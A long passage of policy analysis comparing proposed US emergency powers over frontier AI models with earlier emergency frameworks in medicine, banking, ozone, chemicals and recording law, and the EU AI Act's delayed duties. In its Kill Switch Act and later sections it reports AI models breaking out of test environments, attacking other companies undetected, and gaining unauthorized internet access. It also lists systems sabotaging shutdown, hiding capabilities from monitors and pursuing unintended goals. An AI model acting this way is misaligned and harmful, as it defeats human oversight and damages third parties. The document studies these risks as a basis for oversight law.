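Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A developer could sue to block an order issued any other way. But the clause depends on the official's reasons, so a Secretary could send another export letter and describe the danger as a national security concern that falls short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A court could question that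 explanation, because the clause also applies if catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason. Even so, officials would have more freedom to use other laws against a moderate danger than against an extreme one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Section 8 lets officials act on a forecast. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires something to have gone wrong first. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, would have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

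- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

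Only the second requires a minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the fourth covers a coding agent that adopts a goal nobody gave it and deletes some files. The main safeguard against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. On the other hand, if testers found that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, Homeland Security could not act until someone had used it and people had died, unless the model had also misbehaved in one of the other ways.

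Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, days after the public learned that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that incident. OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking skills, and the bill excludes structured testing, though a lawyer could argue that the test ended once the models reached another company's computers. One of the models was also unreleased, and the bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. If "that technology" means the individual model, a new model would be exempt because it had no revenue the year before. Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days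 and then every year, and lets it broaden or narrow them.

An order under the bill has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, apparently without waiting for the Secretary. This lets it sue much earlier than section 8 does. But if nobody sues in time, the order could last indefinitely. A company that ignores an order faces fines of up to $20 million a day.

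### Proposals with fewer settled terms

According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe the trigger for its emergency power as "a serious and immediate danger," without a casualty figure. Hashim and colleagues explain that the Commerce Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and that government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. The Secretary would then have evidence from public employees instead of relying on a verifier hired by the developer. But the emergency power would probably take effect well before those evaluators were in place.

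Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report from September, when no bill text was public. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have.

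Under Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by first showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and adds that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. That seems right, given what Commerce did in June with a letter.

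American law uses both approaches to workplace danger. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, while an inspector who finds one in a factory has to ask a federal judge for an injunction. Going to a judge first can be quick, because judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But if the evidence is unclear, the model stays available under Anthropic's draft and goes offline under section 8. A judge with no technical staff would also have to assess evidence about a model's abilities in a field with few agreed tests, and might refuse an order that a well-advised Secretary would have issued.

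Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the government to be able to block risky training, and wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. The waiting period is a conditional rule that applies whenever a model is much stronger than the last, even if nobody has proved it dangerous. It would also give evaluators time to collect the evidence needed for an emergency order. Amodei opposes a general pause.

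California released recommendations on 18 November that include baseline standards set by the state and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes both these and the federal proposals for leaving triggers undefined, and asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures. Section 8's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so it wouldn't by itself stop California from issuing its own order.

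ARI (2026) suggests a narrower role for emergency powers in its August blueprint. Officials could use them only when an imminent threat goes beyond what existing safety standards cover, and courts would promptly review each use. This would require the government to have standards in place already.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Scope | Duration and renewal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
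| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk: over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Commerce Secretary | Development, release or internal use, in whole or part | 45 days, then 90; renewable on a new finding | Agency hearing, then district court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | Proportionate steps, up to shutdown | No end date | Reconsideration; appeals court |
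| SAFE AI Act announcement | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Stopping dangerous models | Not specified | Not specified |
| Senate draft, as reported | Model judged unsafe | Federal government | Blocking release | Not specified | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Imminent catastrophic risk: 50 deaths or $1 billion | A court, at the government's request | Blocking a model | Not specified | Court approval comes first |
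| California's recommendations | Undefined | State government | Emergency shutdown | Not specified | Not specified |

### How OSHA's emergency power fared in court

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets US workplace safety rules. Since 1970, it has had the power to impose an emergency rule immediately if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and the rule is necessary to protect them. The emergency rule also serves as a proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA must finish within six months.

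OSHA issued nine emergency rules between 1971 and 1983. Opponents challenged six in court, and only one of those survived intact. The last of the nine tightened the limit on asbestos, and OSHA estimated that it would save at least 80 lives in six months. A federal appeals court suspended the rule in 1984 because it found the estimate too uncertain and wasn't convinced that OSHA needed an emergency rule. OSHA didn't issue another until 2021.

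This suggests that an AI order would be hard to defend in court. Judges found the asbestos forecast too weak even though researchers had decades of death records. The evidence against an AI model would probably be test results and reasoning about what someone might do with the model. Section 8 may be a response to this problem, since its standard is somewhat more forgiving than the "substantial evidence" that OSHA had to show.

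The six-month limit also caused trouble. In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency rule to protect health care workers from Covid-19, and in December it withdrew most of the rule because the permanent one wasn't ready. OSHA usually needs far longer than six months to write a significant standard. A short limit on emergency orders works well if the emergency is short or a permanent rule can follow quickly. Otherwise officials have to drop a measure they still think necessary or, under a law like section 8, keep renewing it.

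On 5 November 2021 OSHA ordered employers with at least 100 workers to make sure each worker was vaccinated against Covid-19 or took weekly tests and wore a mask. The rule covered about 84 million people. An appeals court suspended it the next day and another reinstated it in December. On 13 January 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three. The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over dangers at work, whereas people also catch the virus at home, at school and at sports events. It added that OSHA could regulate special risks, such as those to researchers who handle the virus. It did not decide whether Covid was a grave danger.

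An order that names one developer, one model and one danger is closer to the laboratory example than to the vaccine rule. A series of orders that stopped automated AI research across the whole industry would be closer to the vaccine rule, and the Secretary would probably lose in court. The case also shows how much early access to judges matters. The first court acted after one day and the Supreme Court after 69 days. Under section 8, a developer might have to wait 45 days before it could ask a court to review the evidence.

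### Hard cases

Section 8 requires the Secretary to give the developer all the information behind a provisional order at the hearing, with no exception for classified material. If an informant told an intelligence agency that a foreign group was using a model to build a cyberweapon, the Secretary would have to share secrets with company staff who may lack security clearances, or defend the order with unclassified evidence alone. Courts usually require less disclosure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its American wind farms on security grounds had a right to see the unclassified evidence, but not the rest. Drafters could apply the same rule to AI and let a judge examine the classified evidence in private, but section 8 excludes judges at the stage when they would be most useful. The Kill Switch Act has the opposite problem,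 since it gives the company no right to see any evidence during the five days of reconsideration.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, an order can do little. Section 8 binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. An order also covers fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the halted model's outputs, but only when those same parties hold them. Someone unconnected to the developer who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them, and a website that hosts copies on its own initiative can probably continue. For an open model, the Secretary would therefore have to act before release, when the only evidence comes from tests. Under the Kill Switch Act, a rule requiring a company to keep a working off-switch might amount to a ban on releasing weights, because the company can't shut down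 copies on other people's computers. Homeland Security would have to consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions, but it would not have to exempt open models.

A company might also keep a dangerous model for its own use. Section 8 explicitly covers internal use and development, and the largest developers would have a verifier with access to their records. Smaller developers would not, so the Secretary might learn about a model only from the company's own reports. The Senate draft, as reported, concerns only releases, and the Kill Switch Act covers only technology that a company offers to others. Amodei's waiting period applies most directly, since it limits what a company may do internally with a new model. The bill also counts "storage" as a source of catastrophic risk, but section 8 doesn't let an order restrict storage. If the danger is that a foreign government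 will steal the weights, the Secretary could forbid the company to use the model until it improves its security, but the weights would stay where they are.

Then there is the mistaken order against a product that many people depend on. An order is worth its cost, roughly, if

*p* × *H* > *c* × *d*,

where *p* is the chance that the order prevents the harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *c* is what the interruption costs each day and *d* is the number of days. Suppose the harm is $1 billion, the least that section 8 covers, and that shutting down a popular model costs its users $20 million a day. A provisional order that lasts the full 45 days costs $900 million, so the Secretary would need to be 90% sure. An order that only blocks questions about certain pathogens might cost $1 million a day, which lowers the figure to 4.5%. If the danger is a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion, a 0.09%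 chance justifies even the complete shutdown.

Section 8 doesn't require this comparison. A verifier has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks before it has a duty to refer the model, but the Secretary has to consider only the risk. The Secretary may limit an order to particular users, purposes or safeguards, but doesn't have to choose the narrowest order that would work. The bill also provides no compensation if the order turns out to be wrong. Adding a sentence that requires the Secretary to choose the least disruptive effective measure would address much of this with little delay. The Kill Switch Act's proportionality test is close to such a requirement, and rules under that Act would have to consider whether users could switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

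### Whether developers can carry out an order

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June on the day it received the letter. Commerce had asked it to cut off only foreign nationals, but it could not do that. If a developer can't tell which users an order covers, it has to cut off everyone to comply, and the legal power to issue narrow orders is much less useful.

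Developers have also halted work inside their own laboratories. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is good evidence that one developer can quickly stop models on its own computers, but weaker evidence about customers' systems or copies that other companies run, such as the models on Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

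Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have 90 days to write binding rules requiring companies to maintain shutdown controls, including the means to cut off particular accounts. Its voluntary standards for these controls would be due 90 days later, so companies would have to build the controls before the standards were published. The government would verify compliance after an order, but the bill doesn't require drills beforehand.

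A useful drill would test orders to restrict a model as well as orders to halt it. For example, a company might have an hour to block one category of question worldwide, remove access for one group of users and move a hospital's software to an older model, while inspectors recorded what failed. If the company's AI agents help run its servers, the drill would also need to test whether staff can stop the model without its help.

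## What became of frameworks built before they were needed

No government has yet used a law written for an AI emergency, so the evidence on whether such laws work when officials need them comes from older frameworks in other fields. American medicine regulators and central bankers made heavy use of powers Congress had granted years earlier, and governments tightened the ozone treaties far faster than they tighten most treaties. American laws on toxic chemicals and home recording did badly. The outcome of the EU AI Act is still unclear, because legislators postponed its duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, days before the first of those duties were due to apply.

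### Emergency use of unapproved medicines

The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001 led Congress to pass the Project BioShield Act in 2004. The Act called for $5.6 billion to buy and stockpile vaccines and other supplies, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021). It also created emergency use authorization, which lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow the use of a medicine, vaccine or test that it hasn't approved in the ordinary way. Hardly anyone thought this part important at the time, although the FDA had no clear legal authority to do this before, as Marginal Revolution's *The Most Important Act of the Last Two Decades?* (2021) points out.

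Congress set the procedure for emergency authorizations without specifying which diseases or products it would cover. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) first declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. The FDA can then authorize a product if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective," if the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available. Ordinary drug approval requires substantial evidence that the drug works, usually from large clinical trials.

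The power went unused for only six months. In October 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from requiring soldiers to take an anthrax vaccine, because the FDA hadn't properly approved it against inhaled anthrax. The Pentagon then determined that its forces faced a heightened risk of anthrax attack, and the HHS Secretary declared an emergency on 14 January 2005. The FDA authorized the vaccine, noting that this was the first authorization under the new power. Vaccinations resumed, but soldiers could now refuse the vaccine.

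The H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009 was a larger test. The FDA issued 22 authorizations for it, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2021). Iwry (2020) describes a gradual shift in focus after H1N1 from counterterrorism to natural disease. Officials and outside experts also kept discussing the authorization power between emergencies. For example, the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Countermeasures Dispensing* (2010) summarizes a workshop that covered both the power and a plan for mail carriers to deliver medicines.

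When Covid-19 arrived, the FDA issued nearly 400 authorizations in about a year, including the first for a new vaccine. Pfizer applied on 20 November 2020 and received authorization 21 days later. By the time the vaccine received ordinary approval in August 2021, about 200 million Americans had taken at least one dose of a Covid vaccine.

The low standard of proof also allowed mistakes. The FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid patients in March 2020 and withdrew the authorization in June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. The emergency declaration of February 2020 slowed testing at first. Hospital laboratories could normally use tests they designed themselves without asking the FDA, but once the emergency began, the agency expected them to get authorization. It relaxed this policy on 29 February, after weeks of faulty government test kits. FDLI raises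 a longer-term concern that patients who can get an unproven drug have less reason to join the trial that would show whether it works.

Marginal Revolution concedes that without the 2004 Act, the FDA might eventually have found another way to authorize vaccines. The framework therefore deserves credit for the time it saved, perhaps weeks or months, and not for the vaccines themselves.

### The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power

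The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, normally lends only to banks. In July 1932, with banks failing across the country, Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act. The section let the Fed lend to any person or company that couldn't get adequate credit elsewhere, but only in "unusual and exigent circumstances" and with the votes of at least five board members. Congress didn't define those circumstances or cap how much the Fed could lend.

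The Fed made 123 loans over the next four years, worth about $1.5 million in total, and then none for more than 70 years. Congress changed the section only slightly in that time. In 1991, for instance, it widened the range of collateral the Fed could accept, which made the power more useful for securities firms.

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of cash. The Fed lent it $12.9 billion over a weekend and then about $29 billion more to help JPMorgan Chase buy it. On 16 September, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. Congress also moved quickly, but it took nearly two weeks to approve a $700 billion rescue fund. The Treasury asked for the fund on 20 September, the House voted down the first version, and the fund became law on 3 October.

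Because the standard was so loose, nobody could predict how the Fed would apply it. Fed officials said they couldn't lawfully save Lehman because it lacked enough collateral, but the economist Laurence Ball later argued that they could have. A federal court found in 2015 that the Fed had no authority to take almost 80% of AIG's shares in return for its loan. The court awarded the shareholders nothing, and an appeals court later threw out the ruling because the shareholders had no right to bring the claim.

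Congress narrowed the Fed's emergency lending power in 2010. The Fed may now use it only through programs open to many borrowers, needs the Treasury Secretary's approval, and can't lend to insolvent firms. It didn't finish the rule spelling this out until November 2015. The narrower power still worked in the next crisis, when the Fed opened the first of more than a dozen pandemic lending programs on 17 March 2020. Congress corrected a broad power after seeing it used, but only after the 2008 crisis, and taxpayers and shareholders had no say while the Fed was making the loans.

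### The ozone treaties

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, when scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The convention committed its members to cooperate on research and gave them a procedure for adding binding protocols, but did not require them to cut their use of any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs by 1999.

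Members can extend the protocol in two ways. An **adjustment** changes the timetable for substances already on its lists. If members can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. It binds every member about six months after formal notice, without ratification by national legislatures. Adding new substances requires an **amendment**, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

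Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol were fast. In 1990 members replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Amendments have been slower. Members agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the US Senate didn't approve the change until September 2022.

The climate treaties had a similar design but no adjustments. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for developed countries, in 1997. In December 2012 they agreed on new cuts for 2013 to 2020, in an amendment that three-quarters of the members had to accept. It came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

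The adjustment procedure only partly explains the difference. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs, and expert panels reviewed the evidence at least every four years. Greenhouse gases come from nearly every part of an economy, so governments would probably never have let a two-thirds majority set their climate targets.

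### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to let the EPA regulate almost any industrial chemical. It was close to an empty framework, since Congress left nearly all decisions about which chemicals to restrict, and how, to the agency. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and companies could keep selling them unless the EPA acted.

To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. Before ordering a company to test a chemical, the EPA generally had to find that the chemical might pose such a risk, which was hard to do without test results. GAO found in 2005 that in 29 years the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted five.

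Asbestos was the main test. It causes cancer and lung disease, and by the 1980s the evidence against it was about as strong as for any chemical. In July 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products that contained it. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in October 1991 because the EPA hadn't properly compared it with less burdensome options. The court had reason to object, since by the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. But the ruling required the agency to analyze each milder option before it could ban anything, and it barely used the power again for 25 years.

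In June 2016, Congress amended the Act to remove the least-burdensome test, require the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, make it easier for the agency to order tests, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. The EPA finished most of the first ten reviews late. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile asbestos, the only type still entering the country, and by December it had completed rules on four other chemicals. The EPA issued as many restrictions that year as in the Act's first 29 years. Companies challenged several of the rules in court, and the next administration began to reconsider some of them.

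Congress treated polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic oils used in electrical equipment, differently from other chemicals. The 1976 act itself banned their manufacture from 1979, and the ban took effect about on schedule. The EPA never had to prove that PCBs were dangerous, because Congress had already decided they were.

### The Audio Home Recording Act

Winter and Bullock's example of regulating too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. It responded to digital tape recorders, which could make perfect copies of music. Record companies feared that each copy would lead to many more. The Act required digital audio recorders to include a chip-level control that blocked copies of copies, and charged manufacturers a royalty of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media.

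The Act was more extensible than its reputation suggests. The Secretary of Commerce could approve new kinds of copy control, and copyright owners could later ask for a higher cap on the royalty for each recorder. But the Act defined a recorder as a device made or sold mainly to record digital audio, which excluded home computers, and only Congress could change that definition. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, also fell outside the Act, partly because it copied its music from a computer's hard drive.

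The appeals court noted that leaving out computers had been part of a negotiated compromise, so the drafters had fixed the definition to pass the bill, not simply because they failed to foresee the personal computer. California's legislators seem to have done much the same with SB 1047's $100 million test.

### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU AI Act backs its duties for high-risk systems with large fines, but it states many of those duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. The law presumes that a company that follows the standards complies with the matching duties.

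The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). That October, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they adopted an exceptional shortcut. They would skip the formal vote on drafts that did well in public consultation and deal with any remaining comments in the next version. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. The others were still in development in October.

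If the standards are late, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and these carry the same presumption. The Commission hadn't produced any in time for the August 2026 deadline. Many governments were also late in naming the national authorities that would enforce the duties.

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause (Euronews (2025)). That November the Commission proposed a conditional delay in its digital omnibus package. The AI Act's high-risk duties would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and in any case by fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. The European Parliament and the Council of member states kept the fixed dates but dropped the condition.

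Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
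| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The regulation's preamble explains the delay. Without standards or national authorities, companies would have paid much more to comply than legislators had expected, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same duty differently. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Small-business groups wanted the duties tied to the standards because a small firm can't easily work out alone what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is.

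Opponents said the delay would leave people without protection from systems already making decisions about them. BEUC, the European consumer organization, also argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the delay would undermine the efforts of companies that had prepared on time. The EU's data protection authorities acknowledged practical problems but warned of the effect on fundamental rights, and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency (Pingen). In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organizations and experts asked legislators to reject the whole package. The Commission estimated the savings but not the harm, because it made no separate impact assessment.

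EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) goes further and says that industry, which was asking for more time, was mainly responsible for the late standards. BEUC repeats the claim and cites the same letter, but neither gives evidence about who held up which standard. Companies do have an incentive to delay, though, because industry experts fill many of the seats on standards committees, and slow work postpones any duties that can't start without a standard. The Commission's trigger would have written this incentive into the law, at least until the final dates. Fixed dates weaken it, although companies have now seen legislators move a fixed date once. BEUC asked that any extension at least be impossible to renew, but the regulation contains no such promise.

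For some systems the delay will be permanent, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may therefore never have to comply, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from the first sale. Frequent updates may still bring many such tools under the Act, depending on how strictly authorities interpret "significant."

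The Act's rules for general-purpose models did start on time, in August 2025. They relied on a code of practice that was ready when the duties began. Independent experts had drafted it in less than a year, with comments from companies and civil society. The code gives companies less legal certainty than harmonised standards would, because only those standards create a presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for these models.

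The omnibus also complicates the argument that only an agency can keep up with technology. In March 2026 the Council and two parliamentary committees added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, after a scandal over such images generated by the chatbot Grok. The ban applied from 2 December. Like any change to the Act's prohibitions, it required a new act, but only about four months passed between the committees' vote and publication. The ban had the unusual advantage of being part of a bill that legislators had to pass before August.

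### What separates the successes from the disappointments

| Framework | Time before a serious test | What officials must show, or had to | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency use authorization | 5 years | Product may work; benefits outweigh risks | FDA staff who review drugs every day |
| Section 13(3) | 76 years | "Unusual and exigent" circumstances | Central bank staff who lend every day |
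| Ozone treaties | 2.5 years | Agreement among members | National governments, expert panels and a fund |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, before 2016 | 13 years | Unreasonable risk, and no gentler adequate remedy | EPA staff, who also had to find the data |
| Audio Home Recording Act | 7 years | Officials couldn't change the definition | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 years | No standard of proof delayed them | Late standards bodies and new national authorities |

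The legal standard of proof best explains the chemicals case. The EPA lost its asbestos rule after a decade of work, so more staff alone wouldn't have saved the rule. The agency restricted many more chemicals soon after Congress changed the standard. The FDA, by contrast, could act on a reasonable belief.

But the FDA and the Fed were also giving companies something they wanted, authorizations and loans on good terms, so the companies had little reason to sue. The EPA was taking products off the market, and the manufacturers went to court. An order to halt an AI model would meet the same opposition. Of the three successes, only the ozone treaties restricted an industry, and that industry's largest company had substitutes to sell. The FRONTIER Act addresses the part of the problem that a statute can fix, because its "adequate evidence" standard is much easier to meet than the one that defeated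 the asbestos ban.

Staff and money affect whether an agency can use a power when it is needed. The Fed hadn't used section 13(3) for seven decades, yet it could lend billions over a weekend because lending is its ordinary business. Many governments hadn't designated their national authorities under the AI Act despite two years' notice. Both cases support Winter and Bullock's argument that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They also suggest that it is safer to give a new power to an agency that already does similar work than to create an office for it. The FRONTIER Act would instead create a new, unfunded office.

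A clear trigger matters less than one might expect. "Unusual and exigent circumstances" is a very vague trigger, and it worked, though it led to the dispute over Lehman. In emergency medicine, the trigger is a declaration by a named official, who has wide discretion over when to make it. In both cases, everyone knew who could use the power. Knowing this helps less where an official could use the power against a company, because vagueness then makes abuse easier.

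How specific a rule is does not by itself determine whether it works. The PCB ban and the Audio Home Recording Act's copying controls for digital recorders were both specific. The ban worked because PCBs remained the same chemicals, and the controls failed because people moved to other machines. The Montreal Protocol set exact percentages and dates but let its members change them within months, so the part most likely to need changing, the timetable, stayed open. The Audio Home Recording Act left the royalty cap open but fixed the definition of a recorder. In an AI law, the definition of a covered model is the part most likely to go out of date, and many bills fix it in the statute or let officials move it in only one direction.

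### How far six cases can be trusted

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened to them. An unused, forgotten law wouldn't appear in a collection like this, and neither would one that officials used quietly and well. Nobody seems to have counted the frameworks that governments built early and never needed, so the share that prove useful is unknown. Section 13(3) would have looked obsolete to anyone who checked in 2007.

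Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Choosing the factors after seeing the outcomes makes a pattern even easier to find. A slightly different selection of cases could also change the balance of successes and disappointments. Including the stalled list of emerging technologies for export control would add a third clear disappointment. The emergency economic powers law of 1977 would count as a success if judged by use, since presidents have invoked it many times, but one of those uses was to impose the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down.

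Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, pooled evidence from 224 studies of international treaties. They found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, apart from those on trade and finance, and that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed likely to help in other fields. That makes Montreal an unusual treaty and a risky one to generalize from. However, the study doesn't compare treaties that members can adjust with those they can't.

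A fairer test would start from a complete list, such as every power Congress delegated in a given decade for a risk that hadn't yet appeared, and follow each one for 30 years. It would also need to estimate how quickly the legislature would have acted without the framework. In 2008 the Fed acted about two weeks before Congress did. For chemicals, the framework may even have caused delay. Congress left the law unrepaired for 25 years after the asbestos ruling, possibly because it could point to a law already on the books.

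## The argument for building an AI framework early, premise by premise

Nobody knows how many early frameworks turned out to be useless, so the historical cases can't settle whether governments should build one for AI now. Supporters have to argue from what they expect AI to do. Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made the fullest version of this argument in April 2026 and called their strategy radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but would hire experts, collect information about frontier models and prepare flexible legal powers, so that they have good options when they learn what AI can do.

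The case has five premises. Winter and Bullock list the first four as assumptions and argue for the fifth separately.

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or which remedies will work.
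3. Some government oversight of a technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, is inevitable.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.
5. Governments can build it at almost no cost to innovation.

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money and political capital on it. They reason that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worth the spending if it had a 5% chance of improving the outcome of something as large as the Industrial Revolution. This is a good answer to complaints about taxpayers' money, but not to worries about abuse of power or lost innovation, because those harms also grow with the importance of AI.

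### How much depends on the forecast

Winter and Bullock don't defend the ten-year forecast. Bullock (2026) later used about 15 years and wrote that even a small chance would be enough. A skeptic can object that a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous stake will justify almost any policy, including opposite ones. Winter and Bullock use much the same objection against the strict precautionary principle, which forbids a risky activity until someone proves it safe. Powerful AI might cause a catastrophe, they write, but it might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so high stakes alone don't favor restriction. Their own measures also need more support than high stakes, so the argument depends on the fifth premise as well, because only a measure that barely hinders innovation preserves AI's benefits.

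The events of 2026 have made the forecast matter less. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and to AI agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. A government can want early warning of such incidents without believing that a new industrial revolution is coming, though without that belief it would have a harder time justifying an almost unlimited budget.

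### Waiting as an option

If nobody knows what AI will do, one response is to wait and find out. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A real option gives a company the right to make an investment without obliging it to. The right is worth more when the future is uncertain, because the company can skip the investment if it starts to look bad. Rinehart thinks regulators have a similar option and lose it if they write a rule too early.

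A made-up example shows when this is correct. Suppose a rule would cost society $1 billion that it cannot recover. There is a 40% chance that the risk is real, in which case the rule prevents $4 billion of harm. Passing the rule now is worth 0.4 × 4 − 1 = $0.6 billion on average. If a year of waiting reveals whether the risk is real, and the risk causes no harm in the meantime, society pays for the rule only when it needs it. The average then rises to 0.4 × (4 − 1) = $1.2 billion, so the value of waiting is $0.6 billion.

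Now suppose the legislature is slow, so $2 billion of the harm happens before a law passes. Suppose also that a framework would cost *k* billion dollars to build and would cut that loss to $0.5 billion.

| Policy | Value if delay does no harm | Value if the legislature is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the rule now | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Wait, then legislate | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
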